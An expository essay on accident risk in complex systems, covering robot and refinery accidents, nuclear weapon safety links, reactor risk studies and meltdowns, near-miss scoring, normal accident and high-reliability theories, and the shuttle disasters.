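Mobile robots cause a larger share of non-fatal accidents than of fatal ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, or 30%, compared with 17% of the deaths Layne counted. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

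*Robotics research in other industries* (Carr, 2023) cites the 41 deaths as evidence that traditional robots have a good safety record. The president of the US robot industry's association told *Business Insurance* that the record is partly due to employers following the association's voluntary standards, which date from 1986. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has compared similar factories with and without the standards. Still, the standards require the kind of barriers and lockout that would have prevented many of these deaths.

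The main international standard, ISO 10218, was written for robots behind fences, but robots increasingly share a workspace with people. Its 2025 revision includes detailed requirements for shared workspaces, which were previously in a separate document. It also covers cybersecurity, because an intruder who changes a robot's program can make the robot dangerous.

### Do fewer small accidents mean fewer large ones?

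Many safety programmes assume that preventing minor injuries will also prevent disasters. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. By that estimate, a manager who acted only after a major injury would miss 329 chances to fix the problem.

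Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check his ratio. Manuele also argued that reducing minor injuries does not reduce serious ones in proportion. Heinrich's ratio was about similar accidents, and it makes much less sense when a company adds up all its injuries. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year from slips and cuts, and a 1 in 50 chance each year of a large explosion. Halving the slips and cuts would halve its injury rate, but the chance of an explosion would still be 1 in 50.

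American statistics fit the critics' view better. Gelman (2026), in *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*, reports that private employers recorded 15.5% fewer non-fatal injuries and illnesses in 2025 than in 2016. Deaths fell by only about 2% between 2016 and 2024. The two series cover slightly different groups of workers, and Gelman, a workers' compensation lawyer, questions whether the injury count is reliable.

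Robots show a similar pattern. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims and a 51% fall in the annual number over the period. The number of robot-related deaths nationally hardly changed. Layne found nine in 2003–07, seven in 2008–12 and nine in 2013–17. This evidence is weak because the deaths are few and the claims come from only one state, but it does not support a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths.

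In South Korea, deaths at work fell by 20% in the first nine months of 2026, to 366, according to Seoul Shinmun's *산재 사망 역대 최저인데…화재·폭발 사망은 46% 늘었다* (2026). The total fell mainly because there were fewer fatal falls. The number of fatal fires and explosions also fell, from 21 to 17, but the number of people they killed rose from 26 to 38, including 14 in a single factory fire in Daejeon. These figures show that the overall total reveals little about the largest accidents. They are not evidence that Korean factories became more prone to disaster, because one such fire can change a year's figures.

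BP's refinery in Texas City had the same problem in a much more dangerous form. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tall distillation tower for hours while its outlet was closed. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower and wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to go off. The liquid filled the tower and overflowed into a drum with a chimney open to the air. It shot out of the chimney and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people in and around temporary offices nearby and injured about 180.

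An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had taken improving injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that its processes were safe. But injury rates mostly measure things like falls and cuts, so using them to judge process safety was like using Machine A in the earlier example to judge Machine B.

BP could have learned more from earlier vapour releases than from its record of slips and cuts. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same drum had released flammable vapour several times in the previous ten years without killing anyone. Those releases were near misses for this explosion, like those that pilots report to their airlines. The refinery's owners had considered replacing the drum with a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, but never did.

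## Nuclear weapons and reactors, 1957 to 2011

Nuclear engineers in the 1950s had almost no accidents to study and could not safely wait for one. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. Its scientists thought such an accident very unlikely but had no method for calculating its probability.

An accidental nuclear explosion could be far worse. In 1959 Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that someone might mistake such an accident for the start of a war, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Engineers therefore tried to work out how the worst accidents might happen before any did.

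### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose an emergency pump delivers no water if its motor breaks or someone has left a valve closed. Either cause is enough, so the engineer adds their probabilities (a close approximation when both are small). If each has a probability of 1 in 200, the pump fails about 1 time in 100. If an accident requires two independent failures at once, the engineer multiplies their probabilities instead.

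Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in 1961 to check the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile, and Boeing later adapted it for computers, according to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*.

An event tree works forwards from an initial failure to everything that might follow. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling water once every ten years, and either of two emergency pumps could replace it. The tree branches at each pump, depending on whether it works. If each pump fails 1 time in 100, the reactor loses its normal cooling and both pumps with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the two methods, using event trees to lay out the possible accidents and fault trees to calculate the probabilities at the branches.

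The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance crew leaving both valves closed. The probability that a shared cause disables both pumps is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The probability that both fail independently is 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.00009. The total is 0.00059, and multiplying by 0.1 gives about 1 in 17,000 a year, six times the earlier figure, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

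| Emergency pumps | Accidents per year if failures are independent | Accidents per year if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 |

A third pump makes the plant 100 times safer if the pumps fail independently, but it hardly helps if a shared cause disables all three. The money would be better spent on making the second pump different from the first, for instance by driving it with steam and putting it in another building.

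NASA once used these methods to calculate the chance that a mission would succeed and got an unacceptably low number. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), this discouraged the agency from making more such calculations until after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. It relied on qualitative methods in the meantime.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

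As a safeguard, crews kept the nuclear material for the first atomic bombs in a separate container and put it into the bomb shortly before use, often in flight. Until then, an accident could set off the bomb's conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion.

In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material built in. They needed less maintenance, were ready for immediate use, and could go on missiles, whose warheads cannot be assembled in flight. In August 1958 an officer told President Eisenhower that with proper controls the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero".

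On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. The break-up pulled out the first bomb's safing pins, as a crew would have done before an attack. Its parachute opened and its fuzing sequence began, but one switch was still set to "safe". The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery the bomb needed. The impact with the ground turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's contacts.

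Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a catastrophe (Connecticut Public, 2013). He noted that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

The fourth device worked, and designers install four in case others fail. But the same switch had failed in other incidents, according to the National Security Archive, and the failures of the other three devices were not independent. A bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft goes through much the same motions as one dropped on purpose, so one event could defeat every device that relied on those motions.

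In another accident, in December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. The Sandia engineer Raymond Wolfgang points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012) that the bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain, killing seven of the 11 crew members across both aircraft. Conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium. The Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States and took until April to recover a bomb from the sea. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed its four bombs. Clean-up crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice,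 snow and water.

The day after the Thule crash, the United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert. This removed the hazard at its source, but only seven years after the Goldsboro crash.

The Department of Defense lists 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. This record is weak evidence that a detonation was unlikely. Even if one had been possible in all 32 accidents, the record would rule out only a probability above about 9% per accident, with 95% confidence. Several of the accidents involved bombs with no nuclear material in place, so the evidence is even weaker.

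### Strong links and weak links

In March 1968 Carl Walske chaired the committee that linked the military with the Atomic Energy Commission. He limited the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal storage and handling, and to one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. A later version of the limits defined a detonation as any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

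The National Security Archive describes the standard differently, as a risk of one in a million per year for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. The two versions are roughly equivalent. If 10,000 weapons each last 30 years and the arsenal has one accident a year, Walske's limits allow about 1.3 detonations per million years.

Engineers could never show by testing that a single part met such a limit. Wolfgang explains that they would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons would ever use. Instead, they put several independent switches in series, each with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing when it should not. The chance that three such switches all close wrongly is at most one in a billion. The designers assume that one switch fails in an accident, which leaves at most a one in a million chance that the other two also close.

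Their approach has three principles:

- Isolation keeps electrical and mechanical energy away from the parts that could set off the weapon. A barrier surrounds these parts, and the only way through is past the switches.
- Incompatibility means that the switches open the path only for a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Designers avoid 440-volt three-phase power, for example, because it is a common commercial supply. One of the signals is a special pattern that shows a person meant to use the weapon, which neither a falling bomb nor a broken power line should produce.
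- Inoperability means that a severe accident ruins the weapon before it can break down the isolation.

The switches that must survive an accident are called "strong links". Sandia Lab News (2013) describes them as tiny mechanical parts that technicians assemble by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers. They can resist a stray electric current, but a fuel fire would eventually make both fail. This common-cause failure would make the figure of one in a million meaningless.

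Designers addressed this with a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails early in a fire. Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel combination lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar, which melts before the lock softens. The weapon fails safe, like Westinghouse's automatic brake, because it can no longer explode by the time the strong link fails.

This design depends much less on anyone's ability to foresee accidents. Earlier engineers had assumed, without testing it, that soldered joints would separate in a fire or that a short circuit would turn the bomb into a dud. Donnell (2011) recounts in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that some short circuits could make the weapon more dangerous. Later designers relied on basic physical properties, such as melting points, to try to keep the weapon safe in any accident, including those they had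 not foreseen. Designers still draw fault trees, but mainly to find the parts that need the strictest control in manufacture.

Leveson calls this approach brilliant and says it succeeded because it used simple mechanical devices and avoided software. Engineers can understand a mechanical lock almost completely, but they cannot exhaustively test a large program. She also credits conservative engineering with keeping false alarms of nuclear attack from ending in disaster, and would keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

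Her explanation is convincing for the newer weapons, but the bombs at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule did not have this protection. Designers developed the three principles because of those accidents, so the clean record before then must have been partly luck.

Changing the design did not make the older weapons safe either. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts reviewed the stockpile and found that in some kinds of accident they could not predict when any of the weapons might detonate. Senior officials decided that gradual improvement was acceptable because no accidental detonation had happened yet, which is the mistake of judging Machine B by its clean record. The experts found this attitude disturbing and pressed for urgent work on four types of weapon. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979.

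### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

A reactor cannot have a weak link of this kind, because disabling a reactor does not make it harmless. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. This heat is about 6% of full power at first and still around 1% a few hours later, which in a large reactor is tens of megawatts. The fuel melts unless water keeps carrying the heat away. Reactor designers therefore relied on backup cooling systems and needed to know how likely these were to fail together.

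The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led for the US government, was the first full estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. His team drew event and fault trees for two American reactors and applied the results to the rest. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors running, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country each year.

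The team expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none, because a strong containment building surrounds the reactor. They estimated that all 100 reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people. The study's summary compared this with the chance of a meteor killing that many people, which made nuclear power look extremely safe.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the stated margins of error were "greatly understated". The study's team had too little data on many failures and no dependable way to estimate common-cause failures or what operators would do in an emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

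Lewis's group still thought the method was worth using. It wanted the NRC to apply fault and event trees more widely, and the NRC published its *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981 for that reason. The group also recommended analysing real near misses in the same way.

On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC disowned the summary, the main pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left valves on their pipes closed, and the crew took eight minutes to notice. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out.

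A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators wrongly believed it was shut. Another instrument seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply that was replacing the lost water. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak. About half the core melted, but the containment held and the accident caused no known deaths.

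Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 the plant's relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. The operators also cut the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the fault in about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979.

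Three Mile Island made the Reactor Safety Study look better in one respect. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, whereas Rasmussen's team had found that smaller leaks and human error contributed more to the danger. A plant manager who used the study to find weak points would have looked in roughly the right place. A letter about the valve could have prevented the accident, although the sociologist Charles Perrow later argued that such an accident was bound to happen in so complex a plant.

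### The prediction and the record

The next meltdown, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, was much deadlier. On 26 April 1986 operators were running a test with several safety systems switched off. In this type of reactor, boiling the cooling water could increase the power, and inserting the control rods could briefly increase it further. The power surged and the reactor exploded. It had no containment building like those at American plants. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the fallout caused thousands of cases of thyroid cancer, mostly in people exposed as children.

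By then, the world's power reactors had run for about 4,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Two meltdowns in that time is a rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years, ten times what Rasmussen's team had estimated.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high swept over the site, which the plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami of less than six metres. The water flooded generators, switchgear and batteries, and only one of the site's 13 diesel generators could still supply power. Three reactors lost cooling and their cores melted.

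This was a large-scale common-cause failure. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of the individual generators would have concluded that losing nearly all of them together was practically impossible, but the flood made it almost certain. The likelihood of a meltdown therefore depended on the likelihood of a large tsunami, and better generators in the same basements would have changed very little. The surviving generator, which was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building, kept two other reactors on the site safe.

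By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. The observed rate of core damage depends on what one counts.

| What one counts, to 2011 | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
| The same reactors, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966) and twice at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 1 in 1,800 |
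| Prediction of the Reactor Safety Study | 0.7 | 1 in 20,000 |

The first row suits a statistical test best, because the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent. If the study's figure had applied to every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents by 2011 would have been about 4%, so the figure was probably too optimistic as a world average.

But the study was about American reactors, which had only one meltdown in about 3,600 reactor-years. If the study's predicted rate was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 1 in 6, so the American record does not refute the prediction. A meltdown rate ten times higher would fit that record just as well. Half a century of operation was therefore not enough to show whether the prediction for American plants was about right or badly wrong.

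A fault tree covers only the accidents that analysts think of. Analysts using these methods also look mainly for parts that fail, and no part failed on the Mars Polar Lander. Leveson describes a similar case, in which a Navy pilot followed instructions to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software launched a live missile that was in a better position. A fault tree that included only part failures would omit this accident.

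### Scoring near misses

After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up the near-miss analysis programme that Lewis's group had recommended. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), plants report faults and unplanned shutdowns, and analysts feed the serious ones into a computer model of the plant. For an emergency that actually happened, they calculate the probability that the remaining defences would also have failed and the core been damaged. An event usually counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and it is "significant" if the probability is at least one in a thousand.

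Analysts can also score a fault that led to no emergency. Suppose a diesel generator fails its monthly test and had probably been broken since the previous one. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for part of that month, say five days, the plant had no backup power during that time. The analysts calculate how much this raised the chance of a meltdown.

The highest score, a 0.4 probability of core damage, went to a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the cables, which knocked out all the emergency core cooling of one reactor. A loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California in 1978 scored 0.3. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 scored only about 0.001, even though it was the event most like the Three Mile Island accident, so a low score is a poor reason to ignore a near miss.

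Adding up the scores gives a rough estimate of how many meltdowns to expect. The 33 significant precursors from 1973 to 1979 add up to about 0.96, and one meltdown happened in that period. American reactors had run for just over 400 reactor-years by then, so the Reactor Safety Study's figure implied about 0.02 meltdowns. The close match between 0.96 and one is partly luck, since Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco supply most of the total and their scores depend on guesses about how the crews would have coped. Even so, the near misses implied a much higher risk of meltdown than the study did.

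The 16 significant precursors from 1980 to 2002 add up to only about 0.06, although more reactors were running and the period was three times as long. This is the best evidence that American plants became safer after Three Mile Island. It does not show how much of the improvement came from risk calculations, because the plants also changed their training, instruments and procedures.

The last of those 16 was again at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists no event at a commercial power plant serious enough to count as an abnormal occurrence, a category that includes significant precursors.

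Lesser precursors have also become rarer. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 in the ten years to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the combined risk, which a manager who only counted precursors would miss.

The scores depend on plant models that have left out some hazards. The NRC did not finish adding earthquakes to the models until December 2017, and it added high winds around 2020. The near miss with the highest score, at Browns Ferry, was a fire that started inside the plant. In 2024 most of the models still left out internal fires or floods, so analysts had to judge these separately.

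Hunter found 16 precursors involving failures of emergency diesel generators in the three years to 2024, matching the record from 1990 to 1992. The increase is not statistically significant over the decade, but the generators also merit attention because a plant depends on them when it loses grid power, as Fukushima did.

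## Whether accidents in complex systems can be prevented, 1979 to 2012

After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry started a new training programme and improved the equipment at similar plants. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, the sociologist Charles Perrow called such steps useful but minor. He came to believe that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them.

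Researchers who had lived aboard aircraft carriers disagreed, because they had watched crews do very dangerous work with remarkably few mistakes. Engineers such as Leveson thought both sides had overlooked most of what engineering can do to prevent accidents.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Four things went wrong at Three Mile Island, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* argues that the operators could not handle all four together because the failures interacted in ways nobody had foreseen.

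Perrow thought two features make such accidents likely: interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant is complex partly because it uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in one stage can show up in another. Tight coupling means trouble spreads quickly and people have little time or slack to stop it.

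| | Simple ("linear") interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

Perrow argued that in a system that is both hard to understand and hard to stop, such as a nuclear plant, small failures will eventually combine and spread before anyone works out what is going on. He called this a "normal" accident because it comes from the nature of the system, even if it is rare. Dams and universities each have only one of these problems. When a dam fails, nobody can stop the water, but everyone can see what is happening. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

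Extra safeguards might not help. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that they add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. In the 1966 partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2011).

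Perrow also thought these systems were almost impossible to manage well. They need central control because tight coupling leaves no time to debate, but they also need local control because they are so complex that only the people near a fault can understand it. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

Three Mile Island fits his argument awkwardly, though. He says himself that three of the four failures had happened before, and the near miss at Davis-Besse had shown how a stuck valve could mislead a crew. The accident surprised the operators, but the manufacturer had enough information to warn them.

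### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

In the 1980s a group of researchers began studying organisations that seemed to do dangerous work safely. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two American aircraft carriers through training and across the Pacific.

When an aircraft lands on a carrier, it catches a cable on the deck, and the crew must set four braking engines for its weight. Setting an engine for too heavy an aircraft can pull the tailhook out, and setting it for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people listen in on the settings and react when something sounds wrong. The carrier Enterprise had taken 250,000 landings, which needed about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought there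 had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years.

Rochlin and colleagues attributed this partly to constant practice. Almost the entire crew changed every 40 months, so nearly everyone was teaching or learning a job. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training before deployment, the risks visibly increased. Even the most junior sailor on deck also had to stop flight operations if he saw a danger, and nobody punished him for a false alarm. This seems to answer Perrow's point about management, since the ship had a strict hierarchy but let its lowest-ranking sailors stop operations.

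Some small errors were also tolerable, such as a slightly wrong setting that might only damage a cable. In air traffic control, rules kept aircraft about five miles apart, which gave controllers time to correct a mistake. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick thought that when errors were too dangerous for trial and error, people learned from stories, simulations and imagination instead.

The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who explained that these researchers thought a well-run organisation could make up for human weaknesses and did not assume that people behave with perfect rationality.

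Dulac and colleagues object that peacetime aircraft carriers and air traffic control are not the kind of system Perrow worried about. Both have a lot of slack. A carrier can delay a landing or divert an aircraft, and controllers divide the sky into sectors that barely interact. Perrow likewise says that air traffic control became less tightly coupled as separation rules and narrow routes were introduced. The junior sailor's authority is also limited to stopping a landing, which is nearly always the safe choice. The operators at Three Mile Island had no similarly safe option, and they made things worse by doing what they had been trained to do.

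The group's definition of high reliability was also generous. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if, on tens of thousands of occasions, it could have failed catastrophically but did not. An airport with 1,000 flights a day could have a fatal crash every month and still qualify. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. The million settings are good evidence about one well-rehearsed task but much weaker evidence about the ship as a whole.

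In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship and killed nine people. A patient-safety newsletter, APSF (2003), says the submarine changed from a high-reliability organisation to a low-reliability one within hours. That may describe the crew's behaviour fairly, but the high-reliability label cannot help anyone predict an accident if it is withdrawn only once the accident has happened.

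### Sagan and the false alarms

American nuclear forces in the Cold War were a better test of the two theories. They had large budgets, strict discipline and many backups, all of which the high-reliability researchers considered important. They were also complex and had to react within minutes, like the systems in Perrow's most dangerous category.

For *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found many close calls. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons got lost and flew into the Soviet warning network. Air Force officers tampered with missiles so they could launch them without orders. An unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for his aircraft's nuclear bombs.

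There were also false warnings of attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because someone was running a training tape. In November 1979 a technician put a training tape into a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and the computer sent realistic details of a Soviet attack to the Pentagon and other command centres. *On Nuclear Weapons and Complex Systems* (2014) includes an account of air traffic controllers warning every commercial airliner that it might soon have to land. The alarm ended after several minutes because no missiles arrived and the radars and satellites showed none. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms within a few days.

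Sagan judged that Perrow's theory fitted this record better. He added that large organisations often fail to learn from accidents because their people have limited time and information and each group protects its own interests. The two training tapes, 17 years apart, support this explanation.

But none of these events started a war. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016) quotes Sagan's conclusion that the military "performed with more success than we should have reasonably expected". Supporters of either theory can cite a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked or that they nearly failed. It is more useful to ask what kept each one from starting a war.

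The 1979 false alarm was caught largely because of the system's design, which let officers check the computer against separate sensors. A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 was more worrying, because another officer might have passed the warning up as genuine. New satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sagan likewise gave much of the credit in the American cases to individuals' common sense, although the carrier researchers could reply that this was exactly what they recommended.

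In both countries a person still had to decide whether to launch, which left a little slack, perhaps only minutes, at the most dangerous point in the system.

### Can anyone refute Perrow?

Perrow said that accidents in some systems were inevitable, but he did not say when they would happen. The article *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record rules out a normal accident later. Even 50 years of safe operation at a plant would therefore not contradict Perrow, although a meltdown would seem to prove him right.

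One reply is that this is true of any claim about rare events, including the claim that Machine B is dangerous. Researchers could still test whether complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others. To do this fairly, they would have to classify the systems before the accidents happened and agree on the classification.

Writers disagree even about which famous accidents fit Perrow's theory. Rochlin and colleagues thought that Bhopal and Chernobyl met his criteria, and MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) claimed that those two disasters, along with Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, bore out his warnings perfectly. Perrow wrote that none of the four was a true system accident. He thought that people had made large mistakes in each case and that all four were clearly avoidable. This supports Hopkins's objection, in *The limits of normal accident theory*,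 that the theory's concepts are badly defined and that it covers very few accidents.

Perrow's answer about these disasters makes his theory less gloomy than its reputation suggests. By his count, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. If even that leak was avoidable, his argument for inevitability still leaves a great deal that people can prevent.

He did warn against taking comfort from how rare such disasters are. He cited a US government estimate that American plants had 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have become disasters like Bhopal. None did, because other conditions were missing. For instance, the wind might have been blowing away from people, or few people might have lived nearby.

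### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Its booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one of them a backup, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. But cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap, and both rings were cold, so this was another common-cause failure, like the flooded generators at Fukushima. Dulac and colleagues say that confidence in the backup helped persuade managers to launch.

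The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's managers then overruled them. The engineers' evidence looked weak because the discussion focused on the flights with damaged O-rings, one of which had launched at 75°F. The link between cold and O-ring damage is much clearer when the flights without damage are included.

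| Temperature of the joints | Earlier flights with recovered boosters | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250. The forecast for Challenger was more than 20 degrees colder than the coldest of those flights. Perrow complained that accident investigators make a similar mistake by blaming whatever conditions they find at the damaged plant and never looking at plants that had the same conditions but no accident.

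The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident. He found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two. The chance of losing two or more was about 39% by the engineers' estimate of the risk, and about one in a million by the managers'. NASA analysts later recalculated the risk per flight using what they had learned over the whole programme, and put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 by the end.

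An estimated risk of 1 in 10 per flight is compatible with the 24 flights that returned safely before Challenger, since a run of 24 safe flights had about an 8% chance at those odds. With 95% confidence, the record ruled out only a risk worse than about 1 in 9. The managers had taken a short record as evidence of a level of safety that it could not have shown.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to accept O-ring damage in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and kept flying. Each safe return made further damage seem more acceptable. On one flight, gas burned a ring to a third of the depth at which tests showed it would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that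 the ring was not designed to burn, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong.

Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that the people involved were mostly following the rules. This is more troubling than if managers had been reckless, because replacing people does little good if the procedure itself leads them to treat warnings as normal data.

It happened again with Columbia, whose left wing was damaged during launch in January 2003 when a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank. On the way home, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke up, killing another crew of seven. Foam had come off on most of the flights for which investigators had usable pictures, and NASA had begun to treat the foam loss mainly as a maintenance problem.

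Dulac and colleagues put more weight on pressure from above. Before the accident, NASA had given shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch deadline for the International Space Station. Such pressure probably made the normalization worse, but the shuttle also had many unresolved problems. At any time, just over 4,000 of its most critical components had more than 3,000 waivers among them, which allowed it to fly despite those problems. Before the accident, an engineer would have had to pick out the foam from thousands of other accepted problems, most of which never hurt anyone.

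### Reason's slices of cheese

The psychologist James Reason offered a simpler picture in the 1990s. He compared a system's defences to a row of slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through. Some holes are mistakes by the people at the controls, and others are older weaknesses, such as a bad design or a shortage of staff, which may do no harm for years.

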